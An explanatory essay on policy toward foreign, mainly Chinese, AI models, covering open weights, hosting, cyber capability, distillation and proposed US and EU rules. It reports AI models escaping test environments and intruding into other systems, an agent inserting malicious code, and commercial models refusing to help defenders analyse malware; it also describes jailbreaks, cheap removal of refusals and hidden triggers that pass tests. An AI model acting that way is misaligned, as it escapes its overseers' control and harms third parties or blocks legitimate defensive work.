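# Controls on AI models from rival states and on foreign AI capable of cyberattack

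## What foreign AI models are and how they can serve cyberattack

A foreign AI model is an artificial intelligence system developed by a company or institute in another country. Most of the models now in dispute between governments are large language models, which learn patterns from vast amounts of text and then write text or computer code on request. Many also work as agents: they run commands, open files and carry out many steps without a person approving each one. A system that writes and runs code can help someone break into computers. Governments are therefore deciding whether a model from a rival state should face rules that a domestic or allied model does not, and what to do about foreign models with strong hacking skills.

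Most of the argument concerns China because most Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the billions of numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model turns a request into an answer. Anyone with enough computing power can run and change such an open-weight model. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, keep the weights of their best models on servers they control, and customers reach these hosted models through a website, an app or a programming interface. People often call open-weight models "open source", loosely, since the developers seldom publish the training data. A model made by training or altering a published one is a derivative model, and it may carry a new name.

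Four Chinese developers matter most here. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, released the model R1 in January 2025 and showed that a Chinese laboratory could approach the best American systems despite US controls on chip exports. Alibaba, the online retail and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models, the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up backed by Alibaba and Tencent, makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, also called Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Z.ai to the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence.

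A model's origin can be mixed, because developers often use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, describes how DeepSeek distilled R1's reasoning into smaller models that cost less to run. It is ordinary engineering for a company to distill its own models. The American complaint is about distillation without permission. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, charges that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to harvest the outputs of American models.

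### How a foreign model reaches its users

The simplest way to use a foreign model is through its developer's app. Someone in Chicago who types a question into DeepSeek's chatbot sends it to DeepSeek, and DeepSeek (2026) states in its privacy policy that it collects, processes and stores such data in China. The company may train its models on what users type, and it reserves the right to share data with public authorities. Christakis recalls in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that in January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a publicly accessible DeepSeek database containing over a million lines of chat histories and access keys.

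When a model runs on its developer's own service, the developer decides which version people use and which filters apply, and can change either without asking them. It can also shut the service down. DeepSeek suspended its service in South Korea while it dealt with the country's privacy regulator, and resumed it within ten weeks.

A government with power over the developer can force the same result. In the clearest case so far, the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the country, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by disabling both models for all its customers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that it had done so by the next day.

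When a foreign model's weights are published, a domestic company can also run its own copy without the developer's involvement. AWS's *Data protection* describes how Amazon does this on Bedrock, its model-hosting service. Amazon copies the developer's software into accounts that only Amazon staff operate, so the developer cannot see customers' requests, the model's answers or the logs. However, AWS's *Data retention* explains that Amazon offers certain models only to customers who accept a setting that lets it share their data with the model's developer.

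The short-term rental company Airbnb, for example, runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where one of them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb has no contract with a Chinese developer and has paid none. The House committees regard the practice as a danger, but accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of user data going straight to China. Airbnb and its service provider can update these copies or switch them off, but Alibaba cannot. Alibaba still controls its next version, which it may sell or withhold.

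Running a model locally does not remove what its developer trained into the weights. Christakis points out that when US government testers ran DeepSeek's models on their own machines, the models still showed political censorship and weak resistance to manipulation.

On the third route, the user does not know that the product is built on a foreign model. In March 2026 the American company Anysphere launched Composer 2, a model for its coding tool Cursor, without saying in the announcement that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. VentureBeat reported that within hours a developer intercepted the tool's network traffic and found Kimi's identifier. Cursor then confirmed the link. One of its executives said the Kimi base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power used for the final model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi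 Tech* (2026). The rest went into Cursor's own training. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further training on data that is mostly code, then reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and the training strengthens what worked.

The maker of such a product sees the user's data, as does any cloud company whose servers it rents. The maker can also alter or replace the model, which Moonshot cannot do. The customer is in the weakest position, because customers cannot choose to avoid a model they do not know is there. Replacing a model may also be slow. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the committees that it would need up to six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, though it could switch most of its other uses to different models almost at once.

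Derivatives are very common, and Luong counted more than 100,000 of Qwen alone. They also involve people who belong to neither the original developer nor the company selling the product. The security firm Protect AI found nothing wrong with DeepSeek's official R1 weights, but it found altered versions, uploaded by others, that could run arbitrary code on the computer of anyone who loaded them. Users could not have judged that risk well from the name "DeepSeek" alone.

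### Why nobody can recall published weights

A model's weights are a file, and once people have downloaded it, the developer has no connection to their copies and cannot delete them. Taking the original off a website affects only people who have not downloaded it yet. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, but acknowledged in August 2026 that it could not control how people used or modified the model after release, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing could certainly stop Chinese companies from releasing weights. Such a ban could keep future models from being released, but it could not recall the copies of GLM-5.3 that people already have.

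Hardware limits who can run these models. Webster notes that the most capable ones can need equipment worth millions of dollars to work at full capacity, which rules out most individuals acting alone but few states or large companies.

A person who downloads a model can also avoid or remove its safeguards. A hosted model is usually trained to refuse harmful requests, while separate filters screen its inputs and outputs and staff monitor accounts for abuse. The filters and monitoring run on the provider's servers, so they don't cover a downloaded copy. The trained refusals are part of the download because they are stored in the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that hold everything it has learned, but further training can change those numbers and undo the refusals.

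The House committees estimated that it cost $4,400 to cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest open-weight model from roughly 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

Hosted models can also be misused. Users find jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request that get past the safeguards, and Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently prevent all of them. But the provider of a hosted model can find an attack in its records, strengthen the safeguards and ban the account. With an open-weight model, only the person running it can do this work, and an attacker has no reason to.

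### The stages of an attack, and their use in defence

A typical intrusion begins with finding a weakness, such as a programming mistake that affects security. For example, a program might accept a message longer than the space set aside for it and let the surplus overwrite other parts of memory. Finding such a flaw means reading a great deal of code or sending a program many odd inputs. Language models are suited to this because they read code quickly and can run continuously.

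After finding a flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the software do what the attacker wants. Writing the exploit is often harder than finding the flaw, because it has to work on a real machine and get past the protections built into modern systems. Testers therefore measure the two skills separately. CyberGym tests how well a model finds known vulnerabilities. According to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ExploitBench gives the model a vulnerability and measures whether it can build a complete working exploit.

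An exploit gives the attacker access to one computer, which seldom holds anything valuable. The attacker then has to explore the network, steal passwords and get into more machines without being noticed, until they reach the customer database or the control system. This takes a long chain of decisions, and one mistake can end the attempt. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, therefore tests models both on narrow tasks and on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that require many steps in a row. Some models can now link several stages of an attack. GLM-5.3 has completed a few multi-stage attacks in simulation, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

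In an interview with Hall in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, attributes much of the danger to the "harness", the software that gives a model access to files and lets it run code. An assessment of the model's weights alone can therefore miss what the same model can do with good tools.

Hacking skill is also hard to separate from general programming skill. *GLM-5.3*, the description Z.ai published with the model's weights, says that cyber ability developed faster than the company expected as it scaled up the later stages of training. Axios reports that Z.ai also deliberately trained the model on cyber tasks, so scaling can't be the whole explanation. Still, developers who train a model to program better should expect it to get somewhat better at hacking.

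Defenders need the same skills as attackers, because a company that wants to repair its software has to find the flaws first, and often writes an exploit to learn whether a flaw is serious. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic at first gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai claims that its GLM models have found over 2,400, some of them in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers.

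Safeguards handle this overlap poorly because attackers and defenders make the same requests. As far as Anthropic could learn, the US order of June 2026 was based on a supposed jailbreak that amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. Refusals can also hinder defenders. In summer 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a test and intruded into Hugging Face's systems. Commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, Hall reports, and Hugging Face investigated with a Chinese open-weight model instead. Attackers and defenders differ mostly in timing. A repair protects people only after they install it, and until then an attacker with an equally good model can use the same flaw.

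### What a rule can apply to

"Banning Chinese AI" could mean at least six different things.

| A rule on | What it controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developing | How a company trains a model, and with what equipment | US limits on the advanced chips that Chinese developers may buy |
| Releasing | Whether a developer may publish weights or open a service | The halt to open-weight releases that Beijing could order, in Webster's view |
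| Exporting | Whether people abroad may have a model or access to it | The US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Importing | Whether a foreign model or service may enter the country | Italy's ban on DeepSeek |
| Hosting | Which models or apps domestic platforms may offer | A Berlin regulator's request that Apple and Google remove DeepSeek's app, which both declined |
| Using | Who may run a model, and for what work | The House chairmen's proposal to bar Chinese models from federal contract work |

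A government can regulate development and release directly only where it has authority over the developer. The US government can order Anthropic to switch off a model within hours, but it can't do this to Z.ai, so its rules for Z.ai's GLM models have to apply to chips, imports, domestic hosts and users. What a rule covers depends on which of these it targets. A ban on DeepSeek's app stops data from flowing to China but doesn't stop people from running copies of the model they have downloaded. A rule for cloud companies doesn't cover a firm that uses its own servers, and a rule on use can be applied to a product like Composer 2 only if someone knows which model it is built on.

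### Whose adversary

US law and rules designate certain states as "foreign adversaries", and the American bills on AI name China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Which states count as rivals depends on which government is speaking, and for Beijing the rival's models are Claude and GPT. The order of June 2026 treated rivals and friends alike, cutting off British, Japanese and Chinese customers as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees. In *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Chinese experts call American scrutiny of Chinese models a political campaign to protect US technological dominance.

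Proposals for dealing with these models fall into four broad groups. Those who favour control by origin want special restrictions on any model developed under a rival government's authority, because they worry about what that government could make its companies do. Those who favour control by capability would test each model's capabilities and apply the same limits to all that cross a given threshold, whoever built them. A third group would keep foreign open-weight models available, because a ban takes them away from researchers, businesses and defenders while attackers keep their copies. Others want rival governments to agree on limits that each would impose on its own developers.

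## The case for stricter controls on models from rival states

Supporters of control by origin worry about the government behind the developer, and do not claim that American models are harmless. They argue that while an American company can fight an order in court, a Chinese company cannot refuse the Communist Party, so anyone who relies on a Chinese model has to trust the Party as well.

In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Remler (2026) sorts the resulting risks into six kinds. He separates harm the Chinese state does by using a model itself from harm that follows from the model's spread abroad, then divides each by whether it concerns physical force ("kinetic"), beliefs and information ("cognitive"), or industries and markets ("economic-technological"). The last column below adds what changes when a foreign user runs a local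 copy.

| Remler's category | What it covers | Effect of running a local copy |
|---|---|---|
| Military modernisation (state use, kinetic) | AI in Chinese weapons, command networks and intelligence analysis | None |
| Information control (state use, cognitive) | Surveillance, censorship and influence campaigns | None |
| Industrial dominance (state use, economic) | Self-sufficiency and advantage in strategic industries | Little, though it denies the developer income |
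| Proxy empowerment (spread, kinetic) | Hostile states and groups using open weights with weak safeguards | None, since free download is the source of the risk |
| Systemic presence (spread, cognitive) | Access to users' data, and the spread of Party views | Stops the flow of data but leaves the trained-in views |
| Economic leverage (spread, economic) | Dependence that Beijing could exploit | Weakens it, since the copy keeps working |

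China's armed forces, censors and factories would keep using Chinese models even if no American company did. To address this, Remler proposes weakening China's overall capacity to develop AI, for example through tighter controls on chip exports. A rule on which models Americans may use mainly affects data access, trained-in behaviour and dependence.

### The House inquiry

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published *Beijing's AI Playbook* on 20 November 2026, after a seven-month inquiry. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, in April and to DoorDash in July. All three supplied documents and briefed committee staff. The committees also received classified briefings and held closed-door roundtables with agencies, companies and academics. They consulted American AI developers,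 among others, and those developers compete with the Chinese laboratories for customers.

They first find that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. Bot Mutiny reports that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads from the leading repository over the previous year. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one copy can serve millions of requests while another is only ever tested.

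The company records are better evidence. Besides the assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, Airbnb runs a customised Qwen model that summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls daily, IANS reports. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that cost it at least $5,000 each to run. Neither company paid a Chinese developer, so spending figures would miss their use. The third case is Anysphere's Composer 2, which is built on Kimi. The committees call the three cases "illustrative, not exhaustive". Three companies picked by investigators can't show how common it is for companies to use Chinese models.

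The second finding is that Chinese models appeal to users because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best hosted models. In the latest independent ranking that the committees consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. The committees conclude that no American open-weight model competes with the Chinese ones on both price and performance.

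The remaining findings concern national security. The committees hold that much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities taken from American models, and that Beijing promotes open-weight release to make other countries dependent. They also believe the risks are growing, because the models are becoming more capable and may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. They cite a test in which Z.ai's newest model built complete exploits by itself, and research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects.

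### What Chinese law obliges a company to do

The argument from compulsion usually starts with China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Remler quotes the law's general duty on all organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts". According to a summary by the China Justice Observer, a legal information site, an intelligence agency acting lawfully may also require any relevant organisation or citizen to give "necessary support, assistance or cooperation".

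Neither provision mentions AI or defines what is necessary. Within a month of the law's passage, Tanner (2017) called the new obligations ill-defined and open-ended in *Beijing’s New National Intelligence Law*. According to CCAS's *CHINA-NATIONAL INTELLIGENCE LAW*, the drafters had softened some duties since the May 2017 version and made it less explicit who had to perform them. In theory, a company could use that vagueness to argue that a request is unlawful or unnecessary, but Remler says China has no independent court to hear the argument. The law also codified existing practice while adding significant new principles, according to the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*. The softer wording may have changed little where the law only codified what the agencies already did.

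Other rules apply to models more directly. Remler reports that regulations from 2022 and 2023 require AI systems to "reflect socialist core values" and give the authorities access to training data and model parameters. A 2021 rule requires companies to report security flaws to the government before disclosing them publicly, and Remler infers that Chinese intelligence services learn of such flaws early. If so, running a local copy is only a partial defence. For example, if a flaw let someone hijack a model by hiding instructions in a web page it reads, an agency that knew of the flaw could exploit it on a copy in the United States without further help from the developer.

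So the Chinese state can demand help, and it already makes developers shape their models' political answers. The statutes can't show whether it has ever ordered a developer to plant a hidden trigger. Remler argues that point by analogy with the backdoors that American and allied regulators reported in Huawei's equipment.

A state's power to compel cooperation depends on where people and servers are, as well as on who made the model. The US government's counterintelligence centre warned that China's laws may force American companies' Chinese staff to assist Chinese intelligence work (NCSC, 2023). But an order to Alibaba cannot alter the copies of its Qwen model that Airbnb already runs.

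A state's order to the developer of a hosted service could take effect the same day. The developer could hand over conversations or send altered answers to chosen customers, and Remler points out that customers have no technical means of verifying which model replied. If the model's weights are published, the state would have to make its change before release. Everyone would then download the same file, and outside researchers could study it for years. Tampering with published weights is therefore a riskier way to attack one particular customer, though it could reach far more people.

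### Behaviour that tests may miss

Testers usually give a model many prompts and examine what it does. A model with a hidden trigger can pass these tests because it misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular phrase or date, which the testers may never include. Passing therefore can't prove that a model is safe. Supporters of controls based on origin conclude that users must rely on trusting the developer, and they do not trust a developer who answers to Beijing.

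This argument applies to local copies as much as to hosted services, because the trigger would be in the weights. A model cut off from the internet can't send data anywhere, but if it writes code, it could still put a weakness into a program that people later run elsewhere. Remler thinks this also undermines any attempt to confine Chinese models to harmless work, since code written for a start-up may later reach a defence contractor.

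The argument shows that such a danger is possible, but not how likely it is. It applies equally to any developer the user has reason to distrust, including American ones, so it supports a rule based on country of origin only if origin is a good guide to a developer's trustworthiness.

### Dependence and the Huawei precedent

The committees draw partly on Chinese documents for their evidence that Beijing wants dependence. The State Council, China's cabinet, has directed the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Researchers at a state academy described a strategy of combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", though their paper is weaker evidence of policy than the directive. The committees add that leading Chinese developers are running at heavy losses, with support from state funds and subsidised computing power.

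Supporters of stricter controls also believe that the drawbacks of relying on Chinese models are starting to appear. Under new licences, some big commercial users must negotiate their own deal with the developer. Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models.

The chairmen compare this to Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that the two companies' equipment threatened American networks. Small and rural phone carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. The chairmen see the same pattern in DJI's drones, which had spread through police forces, farms and power companies before the government restricted new foreign-made models in December 2025.

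The comparison works well for how such products spread, since each buyer saves money while any harm to security falls largely on other people. It works much less well for removal. Carriers had to replace physical equipment, whereas a company that drops Qwen can keep its servers and load a different model onto them, though it has to adapt and test the new model and may pay more to run it.

The size of the price gap between Chinese and American models is unclear. Remler cites Chinese models that cost up to 17 times less than American rivals on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. But he also reports that CAISI found an American model that matched DeepSeek's R1 for 35 per cent less.

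The committees' own test case, DoorDash, only partly supports their point, because its six-month estimate covers a single embedded model. The estimate may also be optimistic, since the company has an interest in sounding flexible to Congress. Even so, six months for the hardest case is much shorter than the years the Huawei programme took.

The two cases also differ in what the supplier can do after the sale. A network operator relies on its supplier for updates and spare parts, and its customers' traffic passes through the supplier's equipment. A downloaded model runs without further support from its developer. If Beijing stopped Alibaba from releasing new versions, Airbnb's assistant would still work. It would gradually fall behind newer models, but Airbnb would have time to find a replacement.

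Models are harder to trace than radio equipment, as the chairmen themselves say. A radio stays on its tower with the maker's name on it, while people can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products. A government that wanted every derivative of Qwen out of its power grid might not be able to find them all. This is a good reason to start keeping records now. The Huawei case supports keeping records better than it supports the forecast of another multi-billion-dollar removal.

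Dependence looks more serious outside the United States. Remler agrees that a nimble start-up can switch models with modest effort, but he does not agree that a large enterprise or a ministry in a developing country can. A ministry may need years to switch if it has tuned a model on national data, trained its officials to use it and rewritten its purchasing rules around it. Chinese suppliers may also sell the model as part of a larger package. Remler suspects that opaque contracts would stop such customers from splitting up the package, but he names no contract that does this.

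### Whether adoption helps China's industry and army

Supporters of control by origin also argue that each foreign user strengthens a rival, in part financially. A company that pays for a Chinese hosted service funds its developer directly. But Airbnb and DoorDash, the committees' two best-documented cases of adoption, paid nothing to China. The new licences could change that for large users.

Adoption can also help in less direct ways. Luong describes a loop in which wide use improves a model and the improvements attract more users. According to The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*, a report on the same research, a second source of improvement is the data that Chinese factories, warehouses and robots produce. But a downloaded copy sends no data back to the developer unless its user chooses to share it, and the factories would produce their data whatever Airbnb did.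 According to Remler, if Qwen becomes the usual model on phones and other devices, Alibaba gains influence over chip designers, because it can share or withhold the information they need to make Qwen run well.

The committees found purchasing records about military use of Chinese models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes a notice of 10 July 2026 for a cyber range, a network on which soldiers practise. The notice specified DeepSeek and required the model to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". In October 2024 the military had asked for Z.ai's GLM models on an office network. A request in May 2026 named DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and models from the Shanghai company MiniMax, all required to work on a network without internet access. Another notice concerned medical records.

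These notices show what the Chinese military wants to buy, but the committees identified no live operation in which it had used DeepSeek. The notices also do not show that the developers cooperated, because an army, like Airbnb, can download published weights without their help. For the same reason, the Chinese army would not lose access to Qwen if an American company stopped using it.

The allegation about Z.ai concerns the company's own conduct. People associated with the 1st Bureau of the People's Liberation Army Cyberspace Force visited Z.ai's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees understand that the bureau's work includes cyber espionage. They have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the unit and the company, but they do not say in their public account what anyone discussed.

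Remler adds that Z.ai earns much of its revenue from state-owned enterprises. He wrote in June 2026 that DeepSeek had not publicly responded to evidence of its military ties.

Armies everywhere use their own countries' AI, and Remler himself cites reports that Anthropic's Claude helped American forces choose targets in Iran in 2026. Military use therefore doesn't set Chinese developers apart from American ones. Supporters of controls based on origin are concerned instead that China's army might one day fight the United States.

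### Distillation of American models

In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024, in breach of the owners' terms of use. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique but object to the scale and concealment of these campaigns.

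According to the agencies, the companies avoided detection by buying access through "transfer stations", grey-market resellers that hide where a request comes from, and by sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers. When an American company blocked one route, automated systems switched to another. Moonshot allegedly used data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The agencies consider DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring data this way.

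Some details in the agencies' advisory look wrong. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1 came out in January. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with published weights that anyone can use without a false account. These may be errors in dating and sorting, and they don't refute the main charge, but they make the advisory's individual claims harder to trust.

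The agencies are also more careful than some politicians about the government's role. They write that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which does not mean that the government ordered or paid for the practice. Yusuf Mahmood went further in his April 2026 testimony to the select committee, describing an "illicit, state-backed campaign" whose proceeds feed China's economy and armed forces.

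China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), its spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that companies around the world use, and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. The spokesperson accused Washington of double standards and promised "resolute countermeasures" if it acted against Chinese companies on this pretext. The foreign ministry dismissed the allegations as "unfounded accusations and smears", according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026).

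The ministry has a point about distillation as a technique, but distilling a model that its developer has published for others to use is different from using resellers to get around a ban. In Xinhua's account, the spokesperson did not address the allegation of concealed access.

If the agencies are right, distillation is a strong reason to protect American models better, but a weaker reason to stop Americans from using Chinese ones, because how a developer obtained its training data doesn't by itself make the model dangerous to the person running it. The agencies themselves advise American developers to detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, and share intelligence. The committees also want scrutiny of American companies that sell labelled training data to Chinese laboratories. Forbes put that trade at about $500 million a year, though the committees treat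 the figure as unconfirmed.

### What the committees would do

The House committees make twelve recommendations in five groups. One group calls for building an American open-weight alternative. Another would help buyers learn which models they are running, through a standard for recording a model's origin and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. The other three cover sharing threat information and strengthening defences, penalising illicit extraction, and setting lasting rules with allies.

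Their strictest proposals would bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems and federal contract work, with a narrow waiver process, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security had already ordered DeepSeek's technology off all federal civilian agencies' systems in October, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill introduced in 2025, would restrict federal use of models from all four foreign adversaries. None of these measures alone would stop an ordinary company from using Qwen for customer service.

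Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, says that companies and utilities will always ignore security in pursuit of a lower cost (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). If he is right, labels alone will change little, because buyers who know that a model is Chinese will still choose it for the price. A competitive American model or a ban would then do more than a label.

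Remler would start with testing. He wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, and he wants cloud companies to follow security-testing guidelines for the models they host. He also favours harsher tools, including investment restrictions, but argues that the government can't calibrate them well until it knows more about what the models can do.

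## The case for applying the same rules to every model

Supporters of capability-based controls would extend the testing that Remler wants for Chinese releases to every powerful model, including American ones. They worry about what a model can do and what people connect it to. They argue that neither depends on where the developer is based, so a rule based on nationality would restrict some safe models and leave some dangerous ones unrestricted.

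### MacCarthy's argument

MacCarthy (2026) argues in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* that the risk from Chinese models should be handled like the risk from any other model, through mandatory safety testing. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, explains his reasoning in more detail in two other articles from that summer.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, starts from the premise that ordinary use of any highly capable model carries foreseeable risks, chiefly cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of human control. As evidence, he cites a run of accidents during testing. An agent using Anthropic's hosted model Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 escaped its test environment but did not break into anyone else's systems. Meta's Muse Spark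 1.1, a hosted model, reached the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Most of the models listed are American, perhaps only because American companies report more of their accidents. The incidents show that both American and Chinese developers have this problem, but there are too few to compare how often it happens in each country.

MacCarthy's second premise is that publishing a model's weights is a separate business decision that should not excuse the developer from testing. Meta plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, and he sees no sense in exempting it for that reason while checking version 1.1. The Trump administration's voluntary review apparently leaves out open-weight models. Hosted American models therefore faced more scrutiny in mid-2026 than Chinese models that anyone could download. OpenAI first launched GPT-5.6 to a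 small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

Third, a test needs a consequence, so a model that fails must lose access to the market. MacCarthy's *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026) proposes that a neutral technical body set standards for the three risks, and that authorised auditors test models against them and issue certificates. Because many of the developers are abroad, MacCarthy would place part of the burden on distributors. Cloud companies and sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face would have to confirm that a foreign open-weight model had passed before hosting it.

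MacCarthy's last premise is that a ban on all Chinese models would also remove those that could have passed testing. American companies use Chinese models heavily. He cites the analyst Paul Kedrosky, who puts Chinese open models at more than a third of enterprise use on OpenRouter. If his premises hold, testing would achieve the safety aim of a ban while keeping the acceptable models on the market.

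The usual objection is that testing an open-weight model is pointless because anyone can remove its safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards, by fine-tuning or distilling it, and that the risk of removal is a poor reason to leave safeguards out. His reply is only partly convincing, because the provider of a hosted model can still close the account of a customer who removes them. A better test would assume that someone will remove an open-weight model's refusals, so testers would remove them first and measure what the model can then do. An open-weight model might then fail where an equally capable hosted model passed, but the rule would treat Meta and Moonshot alike.

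### How the EU AI Act does it

To write a rule that applies to every model, legislators must choose a test, set a threshold, list the duties that apply above it, and make someone within their jurisdiction answerable for a foreign developer. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has provisions for each of these. It applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including as a free download, wherever the company is established.

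The duties on these companies have applied to new models since August 2025, and models released before then must meet them by August 2027. Every provider must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. It must also keep technical documentation for regulators and give information about the model to companies that build on it.

Heavier duties begin when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to withdraw a model. Companies can use a voluntary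 code of practice to show that they comply, and OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* notes that American companies have signed it.

Open-weight models get a partial exemption. If the licence is free and open, the developer can skip the technical documentation but still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also exclude models whose licences restrict users above a certain size. Chinese developers that now require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms would probably lose the exemption.

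The Act also requires a developer outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, unless its model qualifies for the open-weight exemption. If the developer clearly excludes the European market, a company that builds the model into a product for European customers takes on the provider's duties instead. A company that modifies a model heavily can also become a provider. The guidelines set the threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original. Cursor's Composer 2 would be well over that threshold. Cursor says the Kimi base accounted for about a quarter of the total computing power, so its own training used roughly three times as much as Moonshot's.

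The threshold is the weakest part, because computing power is only a stand-in for ability. A common estimate of training compute multiplies the number of parameters active at each step by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. DeepSeek published both figures for V3, the model underneath R1:

6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is a third of the EU threshold, yet the model came close to the best American systems of its day. Distillation makes compute a less reliable guide to ability, because training a model on a stronger model's answers reduces the compute needed to match it. Under the Act, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its test results or number of users, so it can correct for this if it acts quickly.

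### Whether the American bills cover foreign developers

Three bills put forward in Congress in 2026 would regulate the most powerful models. Their sponsors wrote them mainly with American companies in mind, and only one has published wording that clearly covers a Chinese developer.

The July text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its definitions do not depend on nationality. They also cover open-weight release, because "deploy" includes making a model available for others to copy or modify. The bill lists releasing an existing model's weights as an example of a substantial modification, which would require a new public report on the model's abilities and risks.

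However, the heaviest duties depend on a developer's revenue and spending. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a developer must hire a licensed outside verifier only if it had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Alibaba might qualify, but a start-up such as Moonshot probably would not, however capable its model. V3 used about a thirtieth of the computing power needed to fall under the bill. The July text lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them, so they could not extend the bill to a small model that turned out to be unusually good at hacking.

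The sponsor's summary places duties concerning models on developers and none on the sites that host them. The Commerce Secretary could order a developer to stop deploying a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million a day. That would be a serious threat to a company with American assets, but much less of one to a company that publishes free weights from Beijing and has no office or bank account in the United States.

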